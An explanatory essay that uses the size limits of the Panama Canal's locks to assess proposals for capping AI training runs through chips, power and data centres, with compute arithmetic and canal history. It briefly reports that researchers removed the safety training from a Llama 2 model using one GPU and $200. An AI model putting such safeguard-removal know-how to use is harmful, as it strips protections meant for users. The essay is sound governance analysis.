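# Panama Canal ship-size limits and the case for capping AI training through chips, power and data centres

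## What a training run needs, and what makes a physical limit governable

The Panama Canal carries ships between the Atlantic and the Pacific through locks, which are concrete chambers that fill and drain to raise or lower a ship. When the canal opened in 1914, the size of its chambers limited the size of the ships that could use it. Owners could not pay to send a larger ship through, so they designed whole fleets to fit. That limit held until a larger set of locks opened in 2016.

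The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models also depend on physical infrastructure. Companies train them on tens of thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that can draw as much electricity as a city. The supply of chips or power, or the size of the buildings, might stop a training run above a certain size, much as the chamber stopped the ship. Governments that wanted more time to prepare for powerful AI would then have a means of pacing, which is deliberately delaying the arrival of AI of a given capability.

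### Chips, data centres and the arithmetic of training

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that combines them with an input to produce an output. A training run is the computation that sets the parameters. For a language model, a program feeds in a passage of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve later predictions. It repeats this over trillions of words. Nearly all of the work is multiplying and adding decimal numbers. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation (FLOP), and the total number of FLOP is the usual measure of a training run's size. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of the hardware. "Compute" means both computing power and the total number of operations a task uses.

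An ordinary processor would do this arithmetic far too slowly, so developers use accelerators, or AI chips, which carry out huge numbers of these operations at once. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from a research institute that tracks AI trends, lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell processors, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as examples. Such chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Analysts commonly measure the computing power of mixed collections of chips in "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100, a Hopper chip. The H100's peak speed is close to 10^15 FLOP/s, or a million billion operations per second.

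A single H100, working at 40 per cent of its peak, would need about 8,000 years to complete 10^26 FLOP. Developers therefore divide the largest runs among thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results over fast network links. They usually put those chips in one data centre, a building or group of buildings with the power supply, cooling and cabling to keep them running. Stargate Abilene, a site that OpenAI is to use, will need enough electricity for the population of Seattle and will cost $32 billion, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

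Four quantities give the size of a run:

total operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

The European Commission (2025) gives this formula as C = N · L · H · U in its guidelines for companies that must work out whether European AI law applies to their models. N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip, and U the share of that peak the chips reach in practice. U is always below one because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier step to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, puts U between 20 and 60 per cent for language models, and the usual length of a leading run at two to four months.

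In one of the Commission's examples, a developer used 370,000 H100 chip-hours to train a language model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards. That is about 1.33 × 10^9 chip-seconds. At their peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s each, the chips could have performed about 1.3 × 10^24 operations. They ran at 50 per cent of peak, so they performed roughly 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The total would be the same whether the developer used a thousand chips for 15 days or a hundred chips for five months.

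A developer with too few chips can run them for longer, whereas a ship too wide for the canal's locks cannot get through by going slower. An American executive order of 2023 made developers report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. At 40 per cent of peak performance, a run of that size needs about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, or about 8,000 for a year. A cap on the number of chips therefore limits the size of a run only if something also limits its length. Run length probably is limited, since Erben and colleagues think it unlikely that a run will ever last more than a year. Even so, extending a run from the usual two to four months to a full year would let a developer do three to six times as much computation with the same hardware. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs already account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

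A chip's peak speed also depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. Moving from a 16-bit to an 8-bit format roughly doubles the peak. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the format.

A separate method starts from the model instead of the hardware. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four more to work out the corrections. Total compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 H100s, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by this shortcut and 4.06 × 10^25 by a more detailed count. At 40 per cent of peak, the hardware formula converts the lower figure into a run of 68 days, well within the normal range. Where outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, the two methods can still differ by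 up to a factor of two. Epoch AI estimates that the compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A twofold difference hardly affects the tracking of such a trend, but it matters a good deal to a company close to a legal threshold, and the Commission asks companies for estimates accurate to within 30 per cent.

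The size of a data centre is a poor guide to the size of any one training run inside it. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site of December 2025 could complete more than 20 runs a month on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Its operator could use it for one very large run, many small ones, or answering customers' questions. A new model also doesn't always require a larger run than the last. OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, although its total for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher.

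### Four properties of compute

The current case for governing AI through hardware owes much of its form to Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by nineteen authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, several universities and other bodies. They start from data, algorithms and compute, the three technical inputs to an AI model. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone can copy them at almost no cost once they are published. Compute comes from physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues argue that it is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and produced by a concentrated supply chain.

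Large training clusters are detectable because of their size. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and its building can cover several football fields. Epoch AI has in effect tested detectability from outside by compiling a public database of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and public documents. On 3 December 2026 it estimated that the database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range from 30 to 79 per cent. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites and mostly leaves out those that began operating before 2024. A government with inspectors and its own satellites should therefore do better. But Sastry and colleagues admit that an owner could conceal a data centre underground or within another industrial site, and that finding the building does not reveal which computations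 take place inside.

Chips are excludable because whoever holds them can keep others from using them, if necessary by unplugging a cable. They are rivalrous because capacity that one company is using is unavailable to anyone else. They are also quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, whereas no one can measure a research team's talent that way. The supply chain was extremely concentrated when Sastry and colleagues wrote. TSMC of Taiwan manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, relying on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML made. Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for the design of data-centre GPUs, the most common kind of accelerator.

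Sastry and colleagues compare chips to uranium, which is also hard to produce and which inspectors have tracked for decades. They acknowledge that uranium, unlike chips, can be detected at a border by its radioactivity. A more serious difference is that a training run produces a file. Once a company releases a model's parameters, or a thief takes them, people can run the model on far less hardware than its training required, and no control on large training runs can reverse the release or theft.

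### What the authors concede

Sastry and colleagues also expect compute controls to become less useful. Each year, better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed for a given level of performance, and better chips reduce the price of each operation, as if shipbuilders kept finding ways to fit more cargo into a hull of the same width. A fixed ceiling in FLOP would therefore let through increasingly capable models. They answer that the most capable models at any given time will still need the most compute, as long as larger runs keep improving results, so controls can still reach the few companies at the frontier. That seems right, but it makes compute a way to influence when a capability spreads, and they say society would have to use the time gained to prepare.

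Some dangerous models may need far less compute than the ceiling allows. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of the total for a model like GPT-4. Researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models using a single GPU and $200. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute controls cannot reliably restrict work on this scale.

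They also expect evasion. Companies and states that cannot buy the best chips may smuggle them, rent them through cloud services, gather larger numbers of weaker ones or, given enough years, build their own supply chain. Progress in training across several data centres would let smaller, less conspicuous sites do what now takes a large one.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) name three of the four properties, all but excludability, and share most of these doubts. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development. Such a halt would depend heavily on chip controls, so it is telling that they list the viability of compute governance as an open research question.

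### Five questions for a proposed limit

The four properties describe what an official could find, count and withhold. They largely leave out two features that made the lock chamber so effective: it limited ship size without anyone having to decide anything, and no ship could go through in pieces. Five questions cover both the properties and these two features, and they apply equally to chips, power, buildings and laws.

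1. Must everyone pass this point? Even the canal was not the only way between the oceans, and a ship too large for it could sail around South America at the price of a longer voyage. A limit on AI with a cheap way around it would mostly change where training happens.

2. Does the object itself stop what is too large, or must an official do so? A concrete wall needs no inspector and takes no bribes. The nearest equivalent that Sastry and colleagues discuss is a chip that communicates at full speed only with a fixed group of other chips, so that nobody could join enough of them into a very large cluster. They class it among ideas that are still "highly speculative". Most other proposals depend on somebody refusing a licence, a sale or a connection.

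3. Can size be measured from outside? Anyone can measure the width of a ship at the dock. Of the four quantities in the formula for training compute, an outsider may be able to estimate the number of chips and their peak speed, but the operator alone knows for certain how long a particular run lasted and how hard the chips worked.

4. How slow and costly is it to raise the limit? The machines that ASML builds took decades and billions of dollars to develop, which suggests that a rival would need a long time to replace them. A limit that a rich company can lift within a year buys a year at most.

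5. Can the thing be divided and passed through in parts? A merchant could split a cargo between two ships, but nobody could cut one ship in half and take the halves through separately. A training run is in thousands of parts from the start, one on each chip. How far apart those parts can be depends on how much data they must exchange and on the speed of the network links between them.

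## How the original locks fixed the size of ships

A ship crossing Panama through the original locks climbs 26 metres to Gatun Lake, an artificial lake that forms much of the route, and comes down on the other side. Going from the Atlantic to the Pacific, it passes through three chambers at Gatun, one at Pedro Miguel and two at Miraflores. The builders put two chambers side by side at each step to give two lanes of traffic, so there are twelve in all. According to the Panama Canal Authority's *Design Of The Locks*, each chamber is 110 feet (33.53 metres) wide and has a usable length of 1,000 feet (304.8 metres). Because a ship has to fit through six chambers of the same size, widening only one or two would not have let larger ships cross.

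### From the chamber to the hull

The Panama Canal Authority, the public body that runs the canal, publishes the maximum ship size it accepts in a yearly notice to shipowners. The limits for the original locks and the dimensions of their chambers are as follows.

| Dimension | Chamber | Largest ship | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width (beam) | 33.53 m (110 ft) | 32.31 m (106 ft) | 1.22 m |
| Length, most ships | 304.8 m (1,000 ft) | 289.56 m (950 ft) | 15.24 m |
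| Length, container and passenger ships | 304.8 m (1,000 ft) | 294.13 m (965 ft) | 10.67 m |
| Depth below the waterline (draft) | about 12.5 m at the shallowest sill | 12.04 m (39.5 ft) | 0.50 m |

A ship of the maximum beam has 61 centimetres of water on each side. Miguel Rodriguez, a veteran canal pilot quoted by National Geographic (2014), described standing on a bridge more than 700 feet from the bow and easing the ship forward with that clearance. Electric locomotives on the lock walls use cables to keep the ship centred. The published figure for the maximum beam varies slightly. The Panama Canal Authority's *OP Notice to Shipping N-1-2025* (2025) gives 32.36 metres in its definitions and 32.4 metres in its rules, while the 2026 edition gives 32.31 metres, or 106 feet.

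Reference works disagree about the longest ship the original locks could take because there are two limits. The general limit is 950 feet, but the authority allows container ships and passenger ships up to 965 feet. (The 2025 notice gives the second limit as 965 feet in one place and 966 in another.) The limit is lower for vessels that need tugs, because the tugs have to go through in the same chamber. A barge without an engine can be only 259.1 metres (about 850 feet) long, including its tugs.

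The sill at the southern end of Pedro Miguel, a raised strip of concrete across the floor of the lock, restricts draft the most. When the water there is at its reference level, a ship at the maximum draft clears the sill by half a metre. The limit applies to draft in the warm fresh water of Gatun Lake, where ships float deeper than in the sea. A ship that draws 12.04 metres in the lake draws roughly 35 centimetres less in the ocean. Some ships have to stay shallower still, because the chamber walls slope inwards near the bottom and a hull with square lower corners would touch them sooner than a rounded one.

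Height is a separate matter. The limit of 57.91 metres above the water comes from a road bridge at the Pacific end.

### How the engineers arrived at 110 feet

The planned width of the lock chambers grew by a third before anyone poured concrete. *The Isthmian Canal* (Rousseau, 1909) reports that a French company that held the works in the 1890s planned locks 82 feet wide, and that an American commission proposed 84 feet in 1901. In 1902 Congress passed a law that required room for the largest ships then in use and for "such as may be reasonably anticipated", which made the width depend on a forecast of ship sizes.

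*The Isthmian Canal*, by the canal's chief engineer (Goethals, 1909), traces the later changes to the planned width of the locks. The engineers whose general plan Congress adopted in 1906 had proposed 95 feet. The canal commission raised this to 100 feet at President Theodore Roosevelt's urging. The width then went to 110 feet on the recommendation of the General Board of the Navy, a panel of senior officers, who wanted room for any increase in the beam of future battleships.

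Others wanted wider locks. A Cunard liner 88 feet wide had just arrived in New York, and a German company had ordered one 90 feet wide. According to Scientific American's *Panama Canal Locks to Be Widened* (1907), the canal's engineers had concluded that the locks should be at least 125 feet wide. A few weeks later, Scientific American's *Build Gatun Locks for the Future* argued for 115 feet, saying that thicker walls and floors would deal with any structural difficulty.

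The extra width was cheap at that stage. According to a newspaper report of the decision, *President Approves Widening Canal Locks*, all the locks would cost about $52.5 million at a width of 100 feet and $57.7 million at 110 feet. The commission thought the difference too small to consider if the Navy needed the width, as it said it did, and Roosevelt approved the change without comment.

Doubts about the locks' size followed almost at once. In *Panama Canal* (1908), the New Zealand newspaper Dominion asked what would happen if ships outgrew the locks in the seven years before the canal was due to open. Bakenhus, Knapp and Johnson (1915), in *The Panama Canal*, reported that the American battleships Congress authorised in 1900 had a beam of 76 feet, those of 1908 had 88 feet, and those of 1912 had about 98 feet. If this continued, they wrote, ships authorised in about 1915 would reach the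 limit. Their estimate is consistent with the recent growth of 2.5 feet a year, which would have brought the beam to between 105 and 106 feet in 1915. On that projection, the Navy's allowance for future ships would have lasted about eight years from its request.

### Decades of slack, then a tight fit

The new locks were much larger than most merchant ships needed. The *Ancon*, which made the first official passage in August 1914, had a beam of 58 feet, according to Linda Hall Library's *Panama Canal*, little more than half the width of the chamber. About 95 per cent of the world's ocean-going ships were under 600 feet long. The engineers had put extra gates inside most of the chambers so that operators could save water by filling only part of the length for a smaller ship. Bakenhus and his co-authors saw no commercial need for the canal to take the very largest liners, which they compared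 to ferries running between fixed ports, but they expected that the locks might begin to hold back the growth of ships "within the next generation".

The limit first affected the Navy, which until the Second World War required all its warships to be able to use the canal so that it could move them quickly between the Atlantic and the Pacific. The clearest result is the Iowa class, four battleships that entered service during the war. Slover's *My Inside Story Behind the Locks Look at the Panama Canal*, a page on a personal website, gives their beam as 108 feet plus one to two and a half inches, which leaves about 11 inches (28 centimetres) on each side. According to Slover, a lump of concrete about 40 feet long on the wall of one chamber at Gatun makes that chamber impassable for them, or nearly so. The designers of the Essex-class aircraft carriers gave the ships an aircraft lift that stuck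 out over the side and could fold up for the passage through the locks.

Merchant ships caught up later, and container ships show most clearly how the locks limited their size. A standard container is 8 feet wide, so a ship within the 106-foot limit could carry thirteen side by side, taking up 104 feet, but not fourteen. Once a ship had thirteen rows on deck, its designers could add capacity only by making it longer or stacking the containers higher, and its length was limited too. The largest container ships nearly filled the lock and carried at most 5,000 TEU (twenty-foot equivalent units, the standard measure of container capacity), according to ENR's *Panama Canal Construction Shapes the Future for Shipping*. Shipping companies call the largest ships that fit the original locks Panamax.

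Owners of bulk carriers, which take loose cargo such as grain or coal, followed the limits more selectively. They built to the canal's limits on length and beam but not to its limit on draft. A typical Panamax bulk carrier has a capacity of 65,000 to 80,000 tonnes, but can take only about 52,500 tonnes through the canal, because a full load would push it too deep. This design was sensible because a crew can reduce a ship's draft for one voyage by loading less cargo, but can't change its length or beam.

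A long, narrow hull has its costs. Part of a ship's resistance to rolling over comes from its width, and for a simple box-shaped hull naval architects measure that part with the formula

metacentric radius = beam² ÷ (12 × draft)

At the Panamax beam and draft, this gives 7.2 metres. For a hull with the same draft and a beam of 39.4 metres, it gives 10.7 metres, so making the ship 22 per cent wider raises the figure by almost half. Making the ship longer does not raise it. Every container stacked on deck lifts the centre of gravity and makes the ship less stable. The crew can compensate by pumping seawater into tanks near the bottom, but the ship then burns fuel to carry that water.

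A long, narrow hull can also be harder to push. Scientific American reported in 1907 that tank tests for the liners *Lusitania* and *Mauretania* had shown "a decided advantage" in making large ships wider for their length, and that German researchers had independently reached the same result. The magazine did not say how large the advantage was. A container ship built to the limits of the original locks is 9.1 times as long as it is wide, compared with 7.2 times for one built to the limits of the larger locks opened in 2016.

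Many owners evidently thought the shorter route worth these drawbacks. National Geographic reported that in 2014 more than half of the roughly 14,000 ships passing through the canal each year were over 100 feet wide. That is about 19 a day. The Panama Canal Authority's *Record Tonnage and Transits of “Super” Vessels* (2006) reported a similar number, 23 passages by Panamax ships, presumably in one day, against a record of 24. According to ENR, Panamax container ships carried more than a quarter of the goods that went through the canal before the expansion. These figures measure traffic, so a ship that made ten passages in a year counts ten times. The authority also uses "Panamax" for any ship at least 100 feet wide that fits the old locks. The figures therefore show that a tight fit was normal at Panama by the early 2000s, but not what share of the world's fleet owners built right up to the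 limit.

### What the wall enforced and what officials enforced

The canal authority asks owners to submit the plans of a new ship before they build it. If anything sticks out from the hull, the plans must include drawings of the ship pressed against the chamber walls, with the distance to the lock's equipment marked. A ship over 274.32 metres long also needs an inspection on its first visit to the original locks. The owner of a ship that will draw more than 10.82 metres must request an approved maximum draft at least two weeks before loading. The authority can refuse passage to any ship that hasn't gone through these steps.

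Almost all of this exists to prevent accidents. A jammed or damaged lock would delay every ship behind it, and the owner of the ship that caused the damage would suffer too. Nobody gains by understating a ship's beam, because a ship that is too wide still cannot enter the chamber. The authority and the owner therefore both want the measurement to be right. This shared interest is rare in regulation, and it probably matters as much as the strength of the concrete.

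The concrete lock walls, though, stop only ships wider than 110 feet. Between 106 and 110 feet, the limit is a rule, and officials can make exceptions. The Panama Canal Authority may let through a ship up to 108 feet wide if it draws no more than 11.3 metres, and it exempts from the ban on excess width any ship it approved for regular passage before 10 March 1981. The Iowa-class battleships, at a little over 108 feet wide, passed through the locks, which an outright ban at 106 feet would have prevented.

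Enforcing the draft limit depends even more on people, because the bottom of the hull is out of sight and a ship 20 centimetres too deep would still clear the sill on a normal day. Lock staff read the depth marks on the hull. If they find that a northbound ship is too deep in Miraflores Lake, between the two sets of Pacific locks, it has to turn round and go back to sea. A southbound ship that is too deep has to anchor in Gatun Lake until the manager on duty considers it safe to go on.

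With tolls, the interests of the canal authority and shipowners do conflict. The authority charges by a ship's internal volume, which it records on a certificate, so a smaller recorded volume means a lower toll. Passing through the locks tests a hull's width but not this figure, so the canal needs rules against forgery that it doesn't need for width. The notice forbids unauthorised changes to the certificates, and the authority treats an altered one as invalid. A developer's own figure for the number of operations in a training run is much closer to the toll certificate than to the width of a hull.

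### The ships that stayed away

The locks limited only the ships that needed to use the canal. The British liner *Queen Mary*, launched in 1934 for the North Atlantic, had a beam of 118 feet, too wide for the locks. This did not matter until 1967, when she moved to California to become a tourist attraction and had to sail round Cape Horn. Oil and mining companies also ran ships on routes that did not need the canal. By the late 1970s shipyards had built tankers that could carry more than 500,000 tonnes, over six times the capacity of a large Panamax bulk carrier. Shipping companies call the big ore and coal carriers "Capesize", after the capes they sail round.

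The Navy eventually gave up the limit too, but for a different reason. In February 1940 the Secretary of the Navy lifted it for the Montana class, a planned group of battleships larger than the Iowas, because the United States intended to build new locks 140 feet wide. The government abandoned the locks in 1942 and never built the battleships, but later American aircraft carriers were also too wide for the canal.

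The canal did not hold back the whole shipping industry. Even container companies, which used it heavily, adopted ships too large for its locks long before the expansion. In 1988 American President Lines introduced the first container ships too wide for the locks, with a beam of about 39 metres. They sailed between Asia and the west coast of North America, and containers for the eastern United States could finish the journey by train. By 2006 many of the newest ships carried about 8,000 containers, against 5,500 at most for a Panamax ship, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panama Is Preparing to Beef Up the Canal*. The newspaper also reported that the neighbouring ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, with their good road and rail links, took the largest share of container traffic. A shipping analyst it quoted expected the canal to lose importance unless it could take larger ships.

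The canal probably delayed the arrival of container ships too wide for its locks. The first one came three decades after container services began in the 1950s, and a fleet that fits the locks can move to whichever route pays best. It is hard to say how much of the delay was due to the locks, because large ships also need deep harbours, long quays and enough cargo to fill them. Bakenhus and his co-authors had predicted in 1915 that the cost of enlarging harbours would at some point slow the growth of ships, with or without the canal.

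The locks limited the size of each ship on one route, but total world trade could still grow. Between 1985 and 2005, the locks stayed the same size while the tonnage of goods moved by sea roughly doubled to 7.1 billion tons, according to AS/COA's *Building a Panama Canal for the New World Economy*. Merchants could split a cargo between ships, send it by rail, or use larger ships on another route.

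The canal's yearly capacity is the number of passages multiplied by the cargo on each ship. By the time the authority was planning its expansion, the number of passages had little room to grow, and its director of engineering told ENR that the canal no longer had the spare capacity it once did. When the number of passages can't grow, a limit on ship size also limits the total cargo of everyone who has to use the canal. World trade as a whole avoided this limit because it had other routes.

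Like the locks, a limit on the largest training run would cap the size of each unit. It would not restrict how many runs companies carried out below the limit, or how much compute they used to serve customers. A cargo split between two ships can be reunited after crossing Panama, but two separate training runs of 5 × 10^25 FLOP produce two smaller models, which developers cannot combine into the model that a single run of 10^26 FLOP would have produced. The cap would therefore constrain AI developers more than the locks constrained shippers, and give them a much stronger reason to look for a way round it.

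## How the canal's limits were raised, and how they still change

The United States built the canal and ran it until the end of 1999. In that time it started building a larger set of locks and planned several replacements for the whole canal, but finished none of them. Panama opened larger locks in 2016 and has since changed the limits on ships several times without rebuilding the locks.

### Plans that came to nothing

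By the late 1930s the Navy wanted ships wider than the locks. In 1939 Congress approved a third set, to be built in six years for $277 million. The new chambers would have been 1,200 feet long, 140 feet wide and 45 feet deep, according to Rogers in *70 years of schemes to improve and enlarge the Panama Canal*. Officials also worried that one well-placed explosion could disable the existing locks, so they planned the new ones a safe distance away. *Enlarging the panama canal for bigger battleship*, published in Popular Science in 1940, reported that the canal's governor thought traffic alone would justify starting work within nine to eleven years.

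Digging began on 1 July 1940. Secretary of War Henry Stimson stopped it on 23 May 1942 to free money for the war, according to Linda Hall Library. By then workers had removed nearly 13 million cubic yards. Rogers describes the excavation as essentially complete, but nobody had built the lock chambers, and the trenches lay unused for 65 years.

After 1945, planners feared that a nuclear weapon could destroy the lock gates, so they turned to the idea of a sea-level canal, which would have no lock chambers to limit a ship's size. In 1948 the Army's engineers settled on a channel 600 feet wide and 60 feet deep, which would have required digging out more than a billion cubic yards. Congress never paid for it, because the Korean War broke out in 1950. There was also little urgency, since a 1947 study had found that the existing canal could handle the expected traffic until at least 1964.

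In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission proposed blasting a sea-level channel with nuclear explosives, and tested the method in Nevada. A presidential commission rejected the method in 1970. It preferred a conventional route through Panama at $2.88 billion, but according to Rogers it also concluded that a sea-level canal was not worth the money. Meanwhile engineers widened the Culebra Cut, a nine-mile channel through the hills, from 300 to 500 feet so that ships could pass each other. This helped the canal handle more ships, but not larger ones.

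The existing concrete locks were therefore only part of the reason the old limit lasted so long. Engineers had designed larger locks by 1939 and had done much of the digging for them by 1942. After that, the canal's owner always had something more pressing to spend money on.

### The expansion of 2007 to 2016

On 24 April 2006 the canal authority's board proposed a new lane with larger locks. The Panama Canal Authority's *Recommends State-of-the-Art Solution to Growing Traffic Demand* (2006) put the cost at $5.25 billion. In it, the authority promised to finish by 2014, double the canal's capacity and pay for everything out of tolls. It expected the old locks to be full by the time the new ones opened. Larger ships were the main attraction, ENR pointed out, because ships pay according to the cargo they carry.

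The board's proposal needed the approval of the president, the cabinet, the National Assembly and finally the voters. In the referendum on 22 October 2006, 77 per cent voted in favour, on a turnout of 43 per cent. Opponents distrusted the trade forecasts or thought the cost estimate was far too low. Some wanted a large port on the Pacific side instead, with trains carrying containers across the country.

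Construction began in 2007. The new locks on the Atlantic side follow the route of the 1942 excavation, which a design study by CPP (2005) had confirmed with only minor shifts. In 2009 the authority gave the contract for the locks to Grupo Unidos por el Canal, a consortium led by the Spanish company Sacyr. Its bid of $3.23 billion was the only one of three below the authority's budget of $3.48 billion. A team led by the American company Bechtel bid $4.2 billion, and another Spanish company bid almost $6 billion. According to ENR's *US Supreme Court Backs Panama Canal Owner in Dispute With Builders*, some senior Panamanian officials worried at the time that the winners could not meet the project's financial requirements.

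The two sides were soon arguing about the concrete. Approving new mixes took nine months longer than planned, and in 2014 the builders stopped work for two months, citing cost overruns of more than $1.63 billion. The locks opened on 26 June 2016, about two years late. The authority put the cost of the whole expansion at $5.4 billion, 3 per cent above its estimate from ten years earlier.

That figure probably leaves out much of what the work cost. The builders said the locks alone cost $8 billion and that more than half of this was still unpaid, which the authority disputes. The overruns eventually exceeded $2.8 billion, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Sacyr v. Panama and the Limits of Recasting Contract Claims*. Arbitrators have mostly sided with the authority. In October 2025 a tribunal dismissed all of Sacyr's claims against Panama, totalling more than $2.6 billion, though a separate case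 about delays was still open. If the builders' accounts are roughly right, the work cost billions of dollars more than the official figure, and they have so far paid most of the difference themselves.

Shipping companies call the largest ships that fit the new locks Neopanamax. The limits at the planning stage and after later changes are as follows.

| Dimension | New chamber | Largest ship, 2008 rules | Largest ship since 2021 |
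|---|---|---|---|
| Width (beam) | 55 m | 49 m | 51.25 m |
| Length | 427 m | 366 m | 370.33 m |
| Depth (draft, for ships) | 18.3 m | 15.2 m | 15.24 m when the lake is high enough |

### What happened to the ships

Shipowners knew the new limits more than eight years before the locks opened. The authority sent them the limits in January 2008, according to Seatrade Maritime's *Panama Canal outlines dawn of new panamax era* (2008). Rodrigue and Notteboom, who study ports and shipping, calculate that these limits allow a ship 25 per cent longer, 52 per cent wider and 26 per cent deeper than the old locks did. Together, those increases give about 2.4 times the volume. The *CMA CGM Theodore Roosevelt*, which went through in August 2017, has a capacity of 14,855 TEU, about three times that of the largest Panamax ship. Container capacity probably grew more than volume because a wider hull is more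 stable.

From 2016, the old Panamax container ships could still use the canal, but its locks no longer protected them from larger competitors on the route between Asia and the east coast of the United States. *Old Ships, Not Enough New Tricks?* (Maritime Professional, 2017) summarised a report by the shipping analysts Clarkson Research, which found that larger ships had pushed Panamax ships out of services through the canal and that this had contributed to a record level of scrapping. The *Hammonia Grenada* entered service in 2010, two years after the authority published the new dimensions, and her owner sold her for scrap at seven years old for about $5.5 million. Brokers told The Maritime Executive (*New Record for Youngest Container Ship Demolition*) that the sale confirmed how fast Panamax ships were losing value.

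The canal was not the only cause, because container shipping also had too many ships and too little cargo at the time. The shipowners' association BIMCO reported that owners had scrapped 150,863 TEU of ships in the Panamax size range by mid-2016, as much as in the previous 19 months. According to Maritime Professional's *BIMCO* (2016), the association offered the new locks only as "one possible explanation".

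In May 2016, large gas carriers that were too big for the old locks sailed from North America to Asia around Africa. By late 2017 all of them used the canal, according to DNV's *Panama Canal Fitting in the new locks*. The old limit had made these ships' voyages longer but had not prevented anyone from building them.

The new locks are also too small for some ships. The largest container ships carry nearly 24,000 TEU and are more than 200 feet wide, according to Professional Mariner's *Panama Canal authorizes transits for larger, wider ships*. The new chambers are 180 feet wide, so these ships could not enter even if the authority dropped its limit on beam, and admitting them would take another construction project.

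### Changing the rules without changing the locks

The authority began with a generous margin. The widest ships it first allowed in the new chambers had six metres to spare, compared with 1.22 metres in the old ones. Tugs hold ships in position in the new chambers, instead of locomotives on the walls, and nobody at Panama had handled such large ships that way before.

In April 2018 the authority announced that it would accept ships up to 51.25 metres wide from 1 June. It gave nearly two years of successful operation as the reason, according to gCaptain's *Panama Canal Increases Maximum Beam for Ships Using Neopanamax Locks* (2018). The change left 3.75 metres to spare and let in container ships with 20 rows of containers side by side instead of 19.

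On 21 May 2021 the Panama Canal Authority raised the length limit, by then 367.28 metres, to 370.33 metres. It had first allowed a series of trial passages, including one in 2019 by the *Triton*, which at 369 metres exceeded the limit then in force. The rules had from the start let officials approve single passages by oversized ships, so the authority could test a new limit before adopting it. After the change, 96.8 per cent of the world's container ships could use the canal, according to the authority's *Panama Canal Extends Maximum Length Overall and Increases Draft for Neopanamax Locks* (2021).

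Neither change needed a referendum or new chambers. The expansion took ten years from proposal to opening, while the wider beam came into force within about two months of its announcement. The rules can't loosen indefinitely, since every increase reduces the space between the ship and the wall. But a published limit is a poor guide to how far its owner could raise it at short notice.

### Limits that depend on rain

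Every passage releases fresh water from the canal's lakes into the sea. The new locks have basins beside the chambers that save 60 per cent of the water for the next ship. When rain is scarce, the authority can save water by letting fewer ships through. It also has to lower the draft limit, because the ships are crossing a shallower lake.

The channels restrict draft, not the floor of the new locks. According to MarineLink's *New Panamax Vessel Requirements*, a ship drawing 15.2 metres clears the sills by 3.05 metres when Gatun Lake stands at 25.91 metres, but clears the critical points in the channels by only about half as much. If the lake falls below that level, the full draft is no longer safe.

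The worst drought in the canal's history came in 2023 and 2024 with El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that usually brings less rain to Panama. The Panama Canal Authority had imposed its first restrictions on ships' draft by 1 March 2023, according to Newsroom Panama's *Panama Canal Sees El Nino Slowing Transits Next Year* (2026). At the lowest point it let through only 22 ships a day. The canal can normally sustain 36 to 38, according to the authority's *Monthly Canal Operations Summary July 2026* (2026), so it had lost about two-fifths of its capacity. Schuler (2026), in *Panama Canal Scraps Planned October Draft Cut—for Now*, reports a queue of up to 154 ships and waits of up to 21 days. The authority gave up its tradition of taking ships in order of arrival and now relies on advance bookings and auctions.

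El Niño returned in 2026. Between May and August, rainfall around the canal was 34 per cent below average, and 44 per cent less water than average flowed into the lakes. The draft limit for the new locks, which is 50 feet (15.24 metres) in good conditions, changed seven times within six months, including a reduction due on 27 December.

| In force from | Maximum draft, new locks |
|---|---|
| 3 July 2026 | 49.5 ft (15.09 m) |
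| 24 July | 49.0 ft (14.94 m) |
| 15 August | 48.5 ft (14.78 m) |
| 2 September | 48.0 ft (14.63 m) |
| October | 49.0 ft (14.94 m) |
| 9 November | 50.0 ft (15.24 m) |
| 27 December | 49.0 ft (14.94 m) |

The Panama Canal Authority's *Draft adjustment in the Neopanamax Locks* (2026) and Kuehne+Nagel's *Panama Canal announces draft reductions and Gatun Locks maintenance measures* (2026) give the July and August dates. The authority had planned the cut to 48 feet for 26 August but postponed it by a week, according to its *Additional Measures to Address Reduced Precipitation in the Canal Watershed* (2026). It twice postponed a further cut to 47.5 feet, the second time without setting a new date. It also reduced the number of daily bookings to 34 starting 4 September and to 32 starting 15 September.

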